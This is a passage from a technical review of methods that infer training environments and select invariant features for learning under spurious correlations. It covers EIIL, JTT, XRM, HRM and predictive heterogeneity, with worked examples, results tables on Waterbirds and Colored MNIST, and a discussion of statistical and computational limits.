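The calculation for colour also explains this failure, with the two features swapped. At 5% noise, a calibrated model that uses only shape is right 95% of the time. EIIL then divides the images by whether shape agrees with the label, so the invariant learner discards shape and keeps colour, which agrees with the label 85% of the time in both parts. When Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM reference with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the reference model caused the failure.

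Creager and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression task, where they could set how much the reference model relied on the spurious input. EIIL recovered the correct solution only when that reliance was strong. EIIL therefore helps when ERM has failed but can do harm when it has succeeded, and the training data alone may not show which is the case. They suggest choosing a reference model that does much worse on validation data containing the kind of change expected later, but such data may not be available.

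### Giving more weight to mistakes

Learning from a biased model's errors is an idea slightly older than EIIL. *Learning from Failure* (2020) starts from the observation that a network fits the examples that follow the spurious correlation before those that conflict with it. The method trains two networks side by side. The first uses the loss (1 − pᶜ)/c, where p is the probability it gives to the recorded label and c is a constant between 0 and 1. This loss puts more weight on examples the network already fits well, which strengthens its bias. The second network weights each example by L_B/(L_B + L_D), where L_B is the biased network's loss on that example and L_D is the second network's loss. If these are 2.0 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8.

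Just Train Twice (JTT), published at the same conference as EIIL, is simpler. It trains an ERM model for a limited time, collects the training examples that this model misclassifies, and trains a second model on the data with those examples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 78.0% for Learning from Failure and 72.6% for a carefully tuned ERM model. Images of waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the collected mistakes. When they replaced every collected example with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by less than a point, so the groups the mistakes come from matter much more than the individual images.

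Neither method has an invariance penalty, and the right weight is hard to find without one. On Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label for 15% of the training images. If each of these counts 5.7 times as much as each other image, colour carries no information about the label. If they count much more than that, the best rule is to predict the opposite of the label that usually goes with the colour. Learning from Failure learned this reversed rule when Creager and colleagues tested it with its default settings. It scored only 15.0% on the training set but 90.0% on the test set, which is more than any model based on shape can reach.

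### The early-stopping problem

All these methods need a first model that makes informative mistakes, but large networks eventually stop making any on their training data. On Waterbirds, an ERM model first learns to use the background and then memorises the exceptions. Creager and colleagues trained their reference model for one pass through the data and got worse results when they trained it for longer. In the JTT experiments, the first model had to train for 40 to 60 passes, and shorter or longer training lowered the final accuracy.

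Researchers have used validation data with group labels to decide when to stop training, although the methods are supposed to work without those labels. Pezeshki and colleagues put the best worst-group accuracy of earlier methods on Waterbirds at 79% with perfectly timed stopping and 68% without it. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned the methods for average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for Learning from Failure. EIIL has the same weakness. Pezeshki and colleagues found that its worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits was 77.8% with labelled validation data and 41.7% without.

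Few labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, about 120 images. But someone has to know what the spurious feature is before they can label any images.

### XRM: two networks that copy each other's mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues' Cross-Risk Minimization (XRM) removes the need for early stopping. It evaluates each example using the prediction of a network that has not trained on it and so could not have memorised it.

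Two networks with the same architecture, called the twins, train on separate random halves of the data, so every training example is new to one of them.

**Label flipping.** Holding data out is not enough, because an ordinary network learns something about the birds as well as the background. Pezeshki and colleagues expect that each twin would then classify about half of the rare examples correctly, which would scatter these examples over both environments. To prevent this, XRM makes the twins more biased. At each step, it takes the class that the held-out twin considers most likely for an example and replaces the example's current label with that class, with probability

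(p − 1/C) · C/(C − 1)

where p is the probability the twin gives to its chosen class and C is the number of classes. For two classes this is 2p − 1. It is zero for a pure guess (p = 0.5) and 0.9 for a confident prediction (p = 0.95). If the prediction agrees with the current label, nothing changes.

Suppose one twin has never trained on a picture of a waterbird on land and assigns a 95% probability to "landbird". There is then a 90% chance that the picture's label becomes "landbird". If it does, the other twin, which trains on this picture, can fit the new label using only the background. Its predictions become more biased, which leads to more label flips in the first twin's half of the data.

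To choose the learning rate and other settings, XRM tries several values and keeps the run that ends with the most labels flipped from the originals. On Waterbirds, the number of flips closely tracked the worst-group accuracy that GroupDRO later achieved. Pezeshki and colleagues discard runs in which the twins misclassify every example of some class, because otherwise a constant classifier like the one chosen for CivilComments could be selected for flipping an entire class.

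An example goes into the first environment if both twins predict its original label, and into the second otherwise. The same rule assigns environments to validation examples, and these environments can replace human group labels when choosing the final model. For GroupDRO, each combination of class and inferred environment forms a group.

Pezeshki and colleagues report that XRM needs both the held-out halves and the label flipping to work well. XRM takes about as long as one ordinary training run.

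### XRM's results

Pezeshki and colleagues trained GroupDRO on seven datasets with three kinds of group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature. MetaShift and ImageNetBG are image datasets.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human group labels | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
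| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 70.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

XRM's eight-point lead over human labels in the overall average comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where the human labels are the two original environments. A model that uses colour does well in every group built from these environments, so GroupDRO does not discourage it from using colour. IRM does much better with the same environments. On the other six datasets, XRM comes within a point of human labels on average, which is a strong result for a method that uses no group labels.

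The inferred labels did less well with two simpler training methods. Averaged over the datasets other than Colored MNIST, giving all groups equal weight yielded 76.4% with XRM's labels and 78.3% with human labels, while discarding examples until all groups were the same size yielded 71.7% and 75.1%. On CivilComments, this second method reached 44.6% with XRM's labels and 71.1% with human labels.

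XRM's advantage over other methods that use no group labels is smaller than the paper's text suggests. On the four most common datasets (the first four in the table), XRM with GroupDRO averages 80.4%. The text gives JTT as the runner-up with 58.9%, but the results also include 79.8% for BAM, which amplifies bias through an extra variable for each example.

A harder test is DomainBed, a benchmark whose environments differ in visual style or location, and whose test environment is missing from the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues used CORAL, a training method that aligns the features of different environments. Averaged over five datasets, accuracy was 61.1% for ERM, 62.8% for CORAL with XRM's environments and 64.2% for CORAL with human-labeled environments. XRM's environments therefore gave about half the improvement over ERM that the human-labeled ones did. The gap between the two was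 largest on DomainNet, the largest of the five datasets, where accuracy was 35.9% with XRM's environments and 42.0% with the human-labeled ones.

XRM is not designed to recover the original data sources. In one DomainBed experiment, the training data consisted of art, cartoons and sketches. Among pictures of houses, XRM put nearly all the art in one environment and all the sketches in the other, but it put every picture of a dog in the same environment. Even so, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.3%, compared with 77.7% using human-labeled environments and 71.6% using random ones.

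### When mistakes point to the wrong examples

Both methods need a biased model, but EIIL's reference model, when fully trained, relies on the feature that predicts best, while XRM's twins rely on the one that networks learn fastest, and the label flipping keeps them from learning much else. XRM can therefore succeed where EIIL's label-noise experiment suggests failure. Pezeshki and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and colour 75%. XRM with GroupDRO reached 82% on the test set, compared with 67% for ERM. But XRM makes results worse when the easily learned feature is the invariant one, as it did on MCOLOR, a reversed dataset in which colour is the invariant feature.

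In the JTT paper, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues left the question of why networks learn spurious features first to future work. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that standard gradient training does this on one artificial problem. Such a proof can explain why networks prefer a shortcut when there is one, but it doesn't show whether the easiest feature in a given dataset is a shortcut.

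Wrong labels are another source of misleading mistakes. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an earlier method, CrossSplit, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data and looks for confident errors on held-out examples, but treats them as signs of wrong labels. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. If one in ten landbirds in Waterbirds were labelled "waterbird", about 350 mislabelled landbirds on land would join the waterbirds that the twins get wrong, far outnumbering the 56 real waterbirds on land. GroupDRO would then put extra weight on a group made up mostly of mislabelled examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tries to deal with both problems together.

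### Recent successors

Newer systems still use XRM as a component. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), for instance, combines XRM's output with the class labels to form extra groups for its training loss.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProME* that environments inferred from a separate reference model reflect what that model has learned, which may differ from what the final model learns. ProME instead infers the environments from the final model itself, after a short period of ordinary training. For each class it computes a prototype, the average direction of that class's examples in the model's feature space. An example's margin is its similarity to the prototype of its own class minus its similarity to that of the other class. Examples with margins below the median form one environment and the rest form the other. Training then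 continues with the IRMv1 penalty and a second penalty on differences in risk.

Splitting at the median avoids deciding what counts as a mistake, but it weakens the contrast between environments when exceptions are rare. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images have a mismatched background. Even if all of them fall in the low-margin half, the background still agrees with the label in 90% of that half, compared with 100% of the other. This difference is no larger than the one between the original environments of Colored MNIST.

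ProME's main result is an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. That access is considerable, because Wang and colleagues use validation data with group labels both to refit the network's last layer after the main training and to choose among saved versions of the model. The baseline figures also come from other papers with their own protocols.

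A more controlled experiment in the same paper compares environments inferred from the model being trained with environments inferred from a frozen reference model. Before the last layer is refitted, worst-group accuracy is 78.9% with the former and 69.0% with the latter. After the layer is refitted using group labels, the choice of model makes almost no difference, with accuracies of 90.3% and 90.6%.

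## Inferring environments by clustering on the feature–label relation

Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM), the method of Liu and colleagues, infers environments without a reference model. Its first module clusters examples by how their features predict the label and treats each cluster as an environment. A second module then selects the invariant features and passes the remaining, spurious ones back to the first.

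### Clusters with a predictive model at the centre

Common clustering methods such as K-means group examples whose inputs lie close together, and the centre of each cluster is a point in input space. In HRM, the centre of a cluster is a prediction rule. Suppose there is one spurious input ψ, and the label follows y = 2ψ in one source and y = −ψ in another. The examples (ψ, y) = (1, 2) and (1, −1) have the same input, so K-means cannot separate them, but they fit different rules. The examples (1, 2) and (−3, −6) have very different inputs but fit the same rule.

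Each cluster j has a model fⱼ, and the label follows a Gaussian distribution around the model's prediction, with standard deviation σ:

hⱼ(ψ, y) = 1/(√(2π)·σ) · exp( −(y − fⱼ(ψ))² / 2σ² )

With K clusters and weights qⱼ that sum to 1, the module minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ)

This is the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of regressions, averaged over the N examples. An example costs little if at least one of the models predicts it well. HRM minimises the objective with expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

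1. **Expectation.** For each example, compute the probability that it belongs to cluster j, which is qⱼhⱼ(ψ, y) / Σₖ qₖhₖ(ψ, y).
2. **Maximisation.** Refit each model by least squares, weighting every example by its probability of belonging to that cluster. Set qⱼ to the average of these probabilities.

Suppose the centres are y = 2ψ and y = −ψ, with σ = 1 and equal weights. The point (1, 2) lies on the first line and 3 units above the second, so its probability of belonging to the first cluster is 1/(1 + e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.99. The point (0, 0) lies on both lines, so its probability is 0.5. The same is true of every point with ψ = 0, whatever its label, because both models make the same prediction there.

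EM also has to find the lines. Suppose the data are (1, 2), (2, 4), (1, −1) and (2, −2), and the first guesses for the slopes are 1 and 0. The first expectation step gives these points probabilities of 0.82, 0.998, 0.18 and 0.002 of belonging to the first cluster. Refitting changes the slopes to 1.88 and −0.88, and a second round to 1.99 and −0.99.

Real data are rarely this clean. EM can stop at a local optimum, and if both models start identical, they stay identical. Liu and colleagues could not prove that their clustering converges to a good division. They explain that such proofs normally need a distance between data points, whereas a relation between features and label is a property of many points together. Jiashuo Liu adds in notes published with the code that the experiments cover only linear models.

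### Why HRM clusters on spurious features only

HRM's clustering starts with the whole input and later uses only the features that the second module has rejected. One reason is that, in the cats and dogs example, sorting the pictures by whether the animal agrees with the label makes the wrong feature look unstable, and the clustering cannot sort them this way if it cannot use the animal.

Liu and colleagues give a different argument, based on their Assumption 4.1. They compare a predictor trained on the spurious features Ψ* alone with one trained on both Ψ* and the invariant features Φ*. Adding Φ* reduces the prediction error, and the assumption is that this reduction is at least as large when the predictors are trained in one environment and tested in another as when they are trained and tested in the same environment. This is plausible because what a predictor learns about Ψ* in one environment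 may be wrong in another, which leaves more error for Φ* to reduce.

Theorem 4.2 then states that, for any two environments i and j,

D( Pⁱ(Y | X) ‖ Pʲ(Y | X) ) ≤ D( Pⁱ(Y | Ψ*) ‖ Pʲ(Y | Ψ*) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Leaving out the invariant features therefore moves the cluster centres further apart, or at least no closer together. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, the divergence is 1.76 for colour alone and 1.42 for colour and shape together.

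The proof shows that the right side minus the left side equals the error reduction across environments minus the reduction within environment i. Assumption 4.1 directly requires this difference to be nonnegative, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem also compares the true environments with each other, and larger distances between them do not guarantee that EM will find them.

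The assumption fails when a spurious feature is informative about the label only in combination with an invariant one. Suppose that clerks at one source stamp every photograph whose recorded label matches the animal, while clerks at another stamp every photograph whose label doesn't match. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the stamp alone gives no information about the label at either source, so clustering on it can't separate the sources. The stamp and the animal together determine the label, but in opposite ways at the two sources, so only clustering on the full input could separate them.

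### What binary labels hide

With a continuous label, the data at a single value of ψ can show that there are two clusters. At ψ = 1 in the example above, the labels concentrate around 2 and −1. If the label is binary, the pooled data at each value of ψ give only the share of examples with label 1, and any set of clusters whose shares average to that value fits equally well.

In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, for example, label 1 makes up 85% of the red digits and 15% of the green ones. Each row of the table describes two clusters that reproduce these figures.

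| Division | Cluster weights | Label 1 in first cluster (red / green) | Label 1 in second cluster (red / green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50 | 85% / 15% | 85% / 15% |
| Original environments | 0.50, 0.50 | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% |
| Colour matches label, or not | 0.85, 0.15 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Partly by label | 0.50, 0.50 | 100% / 30% | 70% / 0% |

If each centre gives a probability for label 1, all four rows have the same likelihood, so maximising the likelihood cannot favour the useful third row over the others, even with more data.

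HRM's Gaussian centre breaks the tie, but for a questionable reason. A narrow Gaussian cannot represent an 85% chance of label 1, so HRM fits two groups to account for the two label values. With σ = 0.2 and the same constant left out of each figure, the loss is 0.42 for the division by colour match, 0.69 for a split by label and 1.59 for no division. The division by colour match would have the lowest loss even if all the images came from a single source. If the input were shape instead of colour, HRM would, for the same reason, divide the images by whether shape matches the label.

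Clusters are easier to identify from the likelihood when the features take many values. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (Li, Zhang and Bing, 2026) describes the chance of label 1 as an average of logistic curves with different coefficients. The likelihood depends only on the average curve, but with enough feature values, fewer combinations of curves can produce it. The gain is slow, however. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) cites a theorem for logistic regressions with varying intercepts in which 100 distinct feature values guarantee that up to nine clusters can be identified.

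Repeated observations of the same individual help more. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) proves that the whole model is identifiable from at least three observations per individual, provided that the clusters' coefficient vectors point in different directions. Applying this result to environments would require knowing that certain examples came from the same source, which pooled data don't record.

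### Assignments that depend on the label

HRM uses each example's label to choose its environment, which risks the distortion caused by splitting the data by label. The damage depends on how the algorithm turns probabilities into assignments.

Suppose two sources are equally large, each has as many cats as dogs, and the recorded label matches the animal 75% of the time. In source A, 90% of the cats and 50% of the dogs are in water. In source B, 50% of the cats and 10% of the dogs are. The algorithm is given these figures, so only the assignment step can go wrong. The correct probability that a cat in water comes from source A is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

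HRM's formula gives a different answer because it compares only how well each model predicts the label from the background. A picture with a water background has a 64% chance of showing a cat in source A and an 83% chance in source B, so the formula gives source A a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.83) ≈ 0.44. It leaves out how much more common water is in source A.

The table compares the results when the algorithm draws each picture's environment at random with these probabilities and when it always picks the more likely one (hard assignment).

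| Assignment | Cats in part A | Picture that looks like a cat has the label "cat" (part A / part B) |
|---|---|---|
| True sources | 50% | 75% / 75% |
| Random draw, correct probabilities | 50% | 75% / 75% |
| Hard, correct probabilities | 70% | 88% / 56% |
| Random draw, HRM's formula | 40% | 67% / 82% |
| Hard, HRM's formula | 0% | 0% / 100% |

Assigning each example to an environment by a random draw from the correct probabilities preserves the invariant relation, even though those probabilities depend on the label. Hard assignment, which picks the most probable environment, distorts the relation, and with HRM's formula it splits the data exactly by label. HRM draws at random, so the distortion here is only moderate. Its formula is exact when the spurious features have the same distribution in every environment. Even then, the draw preserves the invariant relation only if the invariant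 features give no further information about the environment once the label and the spurious features are known.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2013), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering*, found a similar distortion in ordinary clustering. They mixed two overlapping Gaussians with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1.5, then started each algorithm at these true values. EM should stay there. A version of K-means that also estimates the spread moved the means to about ±2.13 and reduced the standard deviations to about 1.3, because hard assignment puts the tail of each Gaussian in the other cluster.

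Another option is to use the probabilities as weights instead of drawing from them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) proves that weighting each example's loss this way gives an unbiased estimate of the loss in a hidden group if the probabilities are correct.

### Measuring predictive heterogeneity

Some of the researchers behind HRM later replaced the likelihood with a direct measure of how much a division helps prediction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Heterogeneity*, first choose a family of models V, such as linear models. The usable information I_V(X → Y) is the amount by which the best model in V lowers its expected log loss by using the input instead of ignoring it. Predictive heterogeneity is the largest increase in this quantity that any allowed division E can achieve:

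max over E of I_V(X → Y | E) − I_V(X → Y)

For Colored MNIST with colour as the only input, the usable information in the pooled data is 0.69 − 0.42 = 0.27. Splitting the images by whether colour matches the label raises it to 0.69, because colour then predicts the label perfectly in each part. Splitting by label lowers it to zero, because all the images in each part then have the same label. Unlike the likelihood of a binary mixture, this measure is clearly higher for the useful split.

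To search for the best division, Liu, Wu and colleagues give each example a probability of belonging to each environment and fit one model per environment. They then adjust the probabilities by gradient descent to minimise the models' loss plus a regulariser. For classification, the regulariser is the negative of the average label entropy within the environments. Without it, the method could bring the loss to zero by splitting the examples by label. For regression, the regulariser penalises differences between the environments' average labels. Ordinary EM cannot solve the problem efficiently because of the regulariser.

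The table compares the resulting environments with those of other methods. In the simulated data, a spurious input is positively related to the label in 80% of the training examples and negatively related in the rest. The negative relation is stronger in the test set. In this version of Colored MNIST, colour always disagrees with the label at test time, and an invariant model can reach at most 80% accuracy.

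| Method | Error on simulated data | Test accuracy on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.737 | 40.6% |
| K-means, then IRM | 0.843 | 25.9% |
| EIIL | 1.431 | 61.0% |
| Predictive heterogeneity, then equal weights | 0.416 | 69.2% |
| Predictive heterogeneity, then IRM | 0.430 | 72.7% |

Giving the two inferred environments equal weight works nearly as well as IRM, so most of the improvement comes from the division into environments. K-means does worse than ERM on both tasks because it groups similar inputs regardless of their labels.

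The objective still does not distinguish spurious features from invariant ones. When the input contains both colour and shape, dividing the images by whether shape matches the label scores just as well as dividing them by whether colour does. In practice the algorithm found the colour division, perhaps because colour predicted the label better in the training data (85% against 80%) and gradient descent reached that solution first.

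### Finding hidden subclasses

Clustering on inputs can work if it takes the label into account in another way. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, trains an ERM model, clusters the features in its last hidden layer separately within each class, and then trains GroupDRO on the clusters. A cluster of waterbirds photographed on land is defined by label and background, so it contains the same exceptions as a cluster based on the relation between the two.

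GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, it reached only 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for GroupDRO with the true groups. The features were the main obstacle on CelebA, where accuracy rose to 87.3% when Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from a large pretrained image model. The same change made results worse on their other datasets.

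### Choosing the number of clusters

HRM's user has to choose K, and the likelihood is a poor guide because its maximum never falls as K increases. Predictive heterogeneity has the same problem. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest increasing K until the measure starts to level off, or checking whether two of the fitted models are nearly the same, which would mean one group has been split in two. In a simulation with four true groups, test error fell as K rose to four and changed little after that. The conference version, *Measuring the Predictive Heterogeneity* (2023), leaves a detailed analysis of the best K to future work.

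Small groups make it harder to choose K, the number of clusters. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering often missed rare subclasses even when they were well separated. GEORGE therefore starts with the K that gives the best silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the clusters are. It then divides the data more finely to find small clusters and discards those that look spurious. Li and colleagues avoid fixing the number of groups. They allow any distribution of coefficients and approximate it with many weighted points. This suits their goal of estimating the average curve, but an invariant learner needs a limited number of environments, each with enough data to compare.

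## Selecting the features that stay predictive

HRM's second module takes a division of the data as given and returns a predictor and a feature mask M. The mask has one entry per input, 1 to keep that input and 0 to drop it. The invariant part is Φ(X) = M ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For the cat and dog photographs, where the inputs are animal, background and signature, the correct mask is (1, 0, 0).

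### The objective

Liu and colleagues fit the mask and the model's parameters θ together by minimising

meanₑ[ Lᵉ(θ, M) ] + λ · trace( Varₑ[ ∇Lᵉ(θ, M) ] ) + α · (number of features kept)

Here Lᵉ(θ, M) is the loss in environment e of a model that receives only the masked input, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

Adding any feature that helps prediction lowers the average loss, even if the feature is spurious. The second term is the simple form of Koyama and Yamaguchi's gradient-variance penalty, which grows when the best way to use a feature differs between environments. An empty mask makes this penalty zero, so it cannot be used alone. A feature unrelated to the label affects neither term as long as its weight is zero, but adding α to the objective for each selected feature removes such features.

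### Three masks compared

Let y = x₁ + noise and x₂ = b·y + noise, with b = 1 in one environment and b = −1 in the other. Both noise terms and x₁ have variance 1. For squared error, the gradient with respect to each input's weight is −2 times the average product of that input and the prediction error.

- **Only x₁.** The gradient is −2(1 − θ₁) in both environments, so its variance is 0 for any weight.
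- **Both inputs, with weights (1, 0).** The prediction error is now the noise in y, and x₂ contains b times that noise. The gradient for x₂ is −2 in one environment and 2 in the other, which gives a variance of 4.
- **Only x₂.** The gradient is 6θ₂ − 4b. It differs by 8 between the environments whatever the weight, so the variance is 16.

| Features kept | Best weights for average loss | Average loss | Gradient variance |
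|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| None | – | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same predictions, since setting the weight on x₂ to zero has the same effect on them as masking x₂. But the penalty depends on the gradient for x₂, which is nonzero even when the weight is zero. Without a mask, the correct predictor would therefore incur an extra penalty of 4λ, which masking x₂ removes, and training would move away from that predictor. With λ = 1 and both inputs available, the best weights are (1.8, 0), and as λ grows they approach the (2, 0) of Koyama and Yamaguchi's example.

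For linear models, Liu and colleagues apply the mask to the penalty directly. They multiply each feature's gradient variance by its mask entry, then sum the squares. The three masks then score 0, 16 and 256, so their order stays the same.

### Soft gates

With d inputs there are 2ᵈ possible masks, and gradient descent cannot move between them because each mask entry is either 0 or 1. One alternative is to draw masks at random and estimate how the loss responds to the probability of keeping each feature. Each draw either keeps a feature or drops it entirely, so the estimates vary widely between draws. *ℓ₀-based Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) notes that the standard estimators for discrete variables still have this high variance.

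Liu and colleagues replace each mask entry with a soft gate, a device from *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018):

mᵢ = max(0, min(1, μᵢ + ε)), with ε drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Training can adjust μᵢ using gradients because the gate changes smoothly between 0 and 1, and clipping still lets the gate close or open completely. The penalty per feature becomes α times the probability that its gate is not fully closed, which is the standard Gaussian cumulative probability at μᵢ/σ. With σ = 0.5, a gate with μ = 0.5 is fully closed 16% of the time, fully open 16% of the time and partly open otherwise, so its penalty is 0.84α. Lowering μ to −0.5 reduces the penalty to 0.16α.

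*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* uses Gaussian noise instead of the logistic noise of earlier relaxations, because the heavy tails of logistic noise often led to inconsistent sets of selected features. *Differentiable Unsupervised Feature Selection based on a Gated Laplacian* (2020) uses the same gates and starts every μ at 0.5, so no feature begins with an advantage.

With soft gates, unlike hard masks, a spurious feature could avoid most of the penalty. A linear model's predictions depend only on the product of gate and weight, so a gate of 0.1 with a weight of 10 gives the same predictions as a gate of 1 with a weight of 1. But with the smaller gate, the gradient with respect to the weight is ten times smaller, and its variance is a hundred times smaller. The noise in the gate counteracts this, because a weight of 10 also multiplies the gate's random fluctuations by 10.

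The clustering module receives the features weighted by the complement of the mask, Ψ(X) = (1 − M) ⊙ X. If the gate on the animal feature is 0.8, the module still receives that feature at a fifth of its size, and a linear regression can undo the shrinkage with a weight five times as large. An invariant feature therefore stays out of the clustering only if its gate is fully open (M = 1).

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

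According to Theorem 4.1 of Liu and colleagues, the learned Φ(X) is the maximal invariant predictor of the given environments. The proof shows only that the objective can reach its minimum at this predictor. It does not rule out other minima or show that training finds this one, and it leaves out the penalty α and the soft gates. The guarantee also applies only to the environments supplied. In the noisy version of the cats and dogs example, the maximal invariant predictor for the two recorded collections includes the background.

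The proof also assumes that the noise in the label is independent of all the inputs. A spurious feature then cannot improve a prediction that already uses the invariant features. The assumption fails if the label influences any input, because that input then contains some of the label's noise.

This can change which feature the objective selects. Suppose b is 2 in one environment and 1 in the other, so x₂ follows y in both but more strongly in the first. The correct mask keeps only x₁ and has an average loss of 1. A mask that keeps only x₂, with a weight of 1/3, has an average loss of 0.67. Its gradient is −2 in both environments, so the gradient variance is zero. The objective is therefore lower for x₂ than for x₁ at every λ, even though the best coefficient for predicting y from x₂ is 0.44 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second.

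The penalty misses this because it measures only whether the gradients differ. IRMv1 would detect the problem, since it requires the derivative to be zero in each environment. A third environment with another value of b would also help, because no single weight can then make all three gradients equal. HRM did well in Liu and colleagues' simulation with inputs influenced by the label, which used three training environments.

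### Where feature masks fail

A mask can separate invariant from spurious information only if the two arrive in different inputs. For example, a dataset might record x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂. The average of these inputs is x₁, but no mask can isolate it. Keeping both inputs with the correct weights of ½ gives a gradient variance of 8 when b is 1 and −1. Colored MNIST has the same problem because each pixel on the digit carries information about both shape and colour, so dropping the pixel loses both.

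Correlated inputs cause a subtler failure. If two inputs are near-copies of the same invariant feature, the penalty α favours keeping one and dropping the other. This barely affects prediction, but the dropped copy goes into Ψ, so the clustering can still divide the data by an invariant feature.

Liu and colleagues restrict HRM to data whose raw variables are already informative, as they often are in healthcare, finance and marketing. HRM selects among these variables, so the ones it drops from the predictor remain available to the clustering step, which needs the spurious information they carry. Liu and colleagues considered learning an invariant representation instead, but it would discard that information.

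### How much the environments must differ

Even with correct environment labels, selection takes more data when the environments are alike. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much the environments differ with a separation parameter γ. For given values of the invariant features, they compute the expected value of each spurious feature in every environment and take the largest gap between environments. γ is the root mean square of that gap. In the example above, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is b·x₁, so γ is 2 when b is 1 and −1 in the two environments, and 1 when b is 2 and 1.

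Their main statistical result concerns linear Gaussian data in which the label influences the spurious features with a strength that varies between environments. With d input dimensions, k of them invariant, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

Well below this number, every method has a large error in the worst case. Above it, the squared error is proportional to 1/γ² and inversely proportional to the total number of examples. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required, other things being equal. If the strength of the label's influence is the same in all environments, no amount of data is enough to identify the invariant part.

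The theorem requires the environments to vary in every spurious direction. With d inputs, k of them invariant, this takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or nine when two of ten inputs are invariant. A large difference between environments in one feature is not enough, because other combinations of spurious features may stay stable. Zhou and colleagues also assume some of the regularity behind the rate without deriving it. A feature mask can work with fewer environments because it chooses only among the recorded inputs, not among all their combinations.

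In simulations with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20%, the same as random selection, to 100%. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

The results on image data are harder to attribute to diversity. On Colored MNIST, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 61% with identical environments to 84% with very different ones, but ERM, which ignores environments, improved almost as much, from 54% to 76%. On Waterbirds, where Zhou and colleagues used the strength of the background bias as a stand-in for γ, ERM gained 16 points and IRM 12. Most of the improvement seems to come from training data with a weaker or less consistent bias, which helps any method.

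### The computational barrier

Enough data does not make the search easy. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an exhaustive search over subsets needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method to reach a given accuracy. Twenty features have only 4,845 subsets of size 4, but the number grows quickly with more features.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a conditional barrier to recovering the invariant direction in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They start from a sparse-recovery problem in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few inputs. They assume that an exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can. They then add a spurious input that follows the label with a different strength in each environment. Even with only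 two environments, a polynomial-time algorithm that recovered the invariant direction here would also solve the sparse-recovery problem.

The hardness comes entirely from the assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with related results about finding hidden cliques in random graphs, but do not derive it from them. In their construction, the hard part is finding the hidden combination within a single environment, and comparing environments only reveals the one added input. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be as hard as the prediction problem it contains, but not that the search for invariance makes it harder.

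Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that searching for invariance is computationally hard even with unlimited data. Given the exact variances and covariances in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether some nonempty set of features has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time.

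The proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a choice of features. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold.

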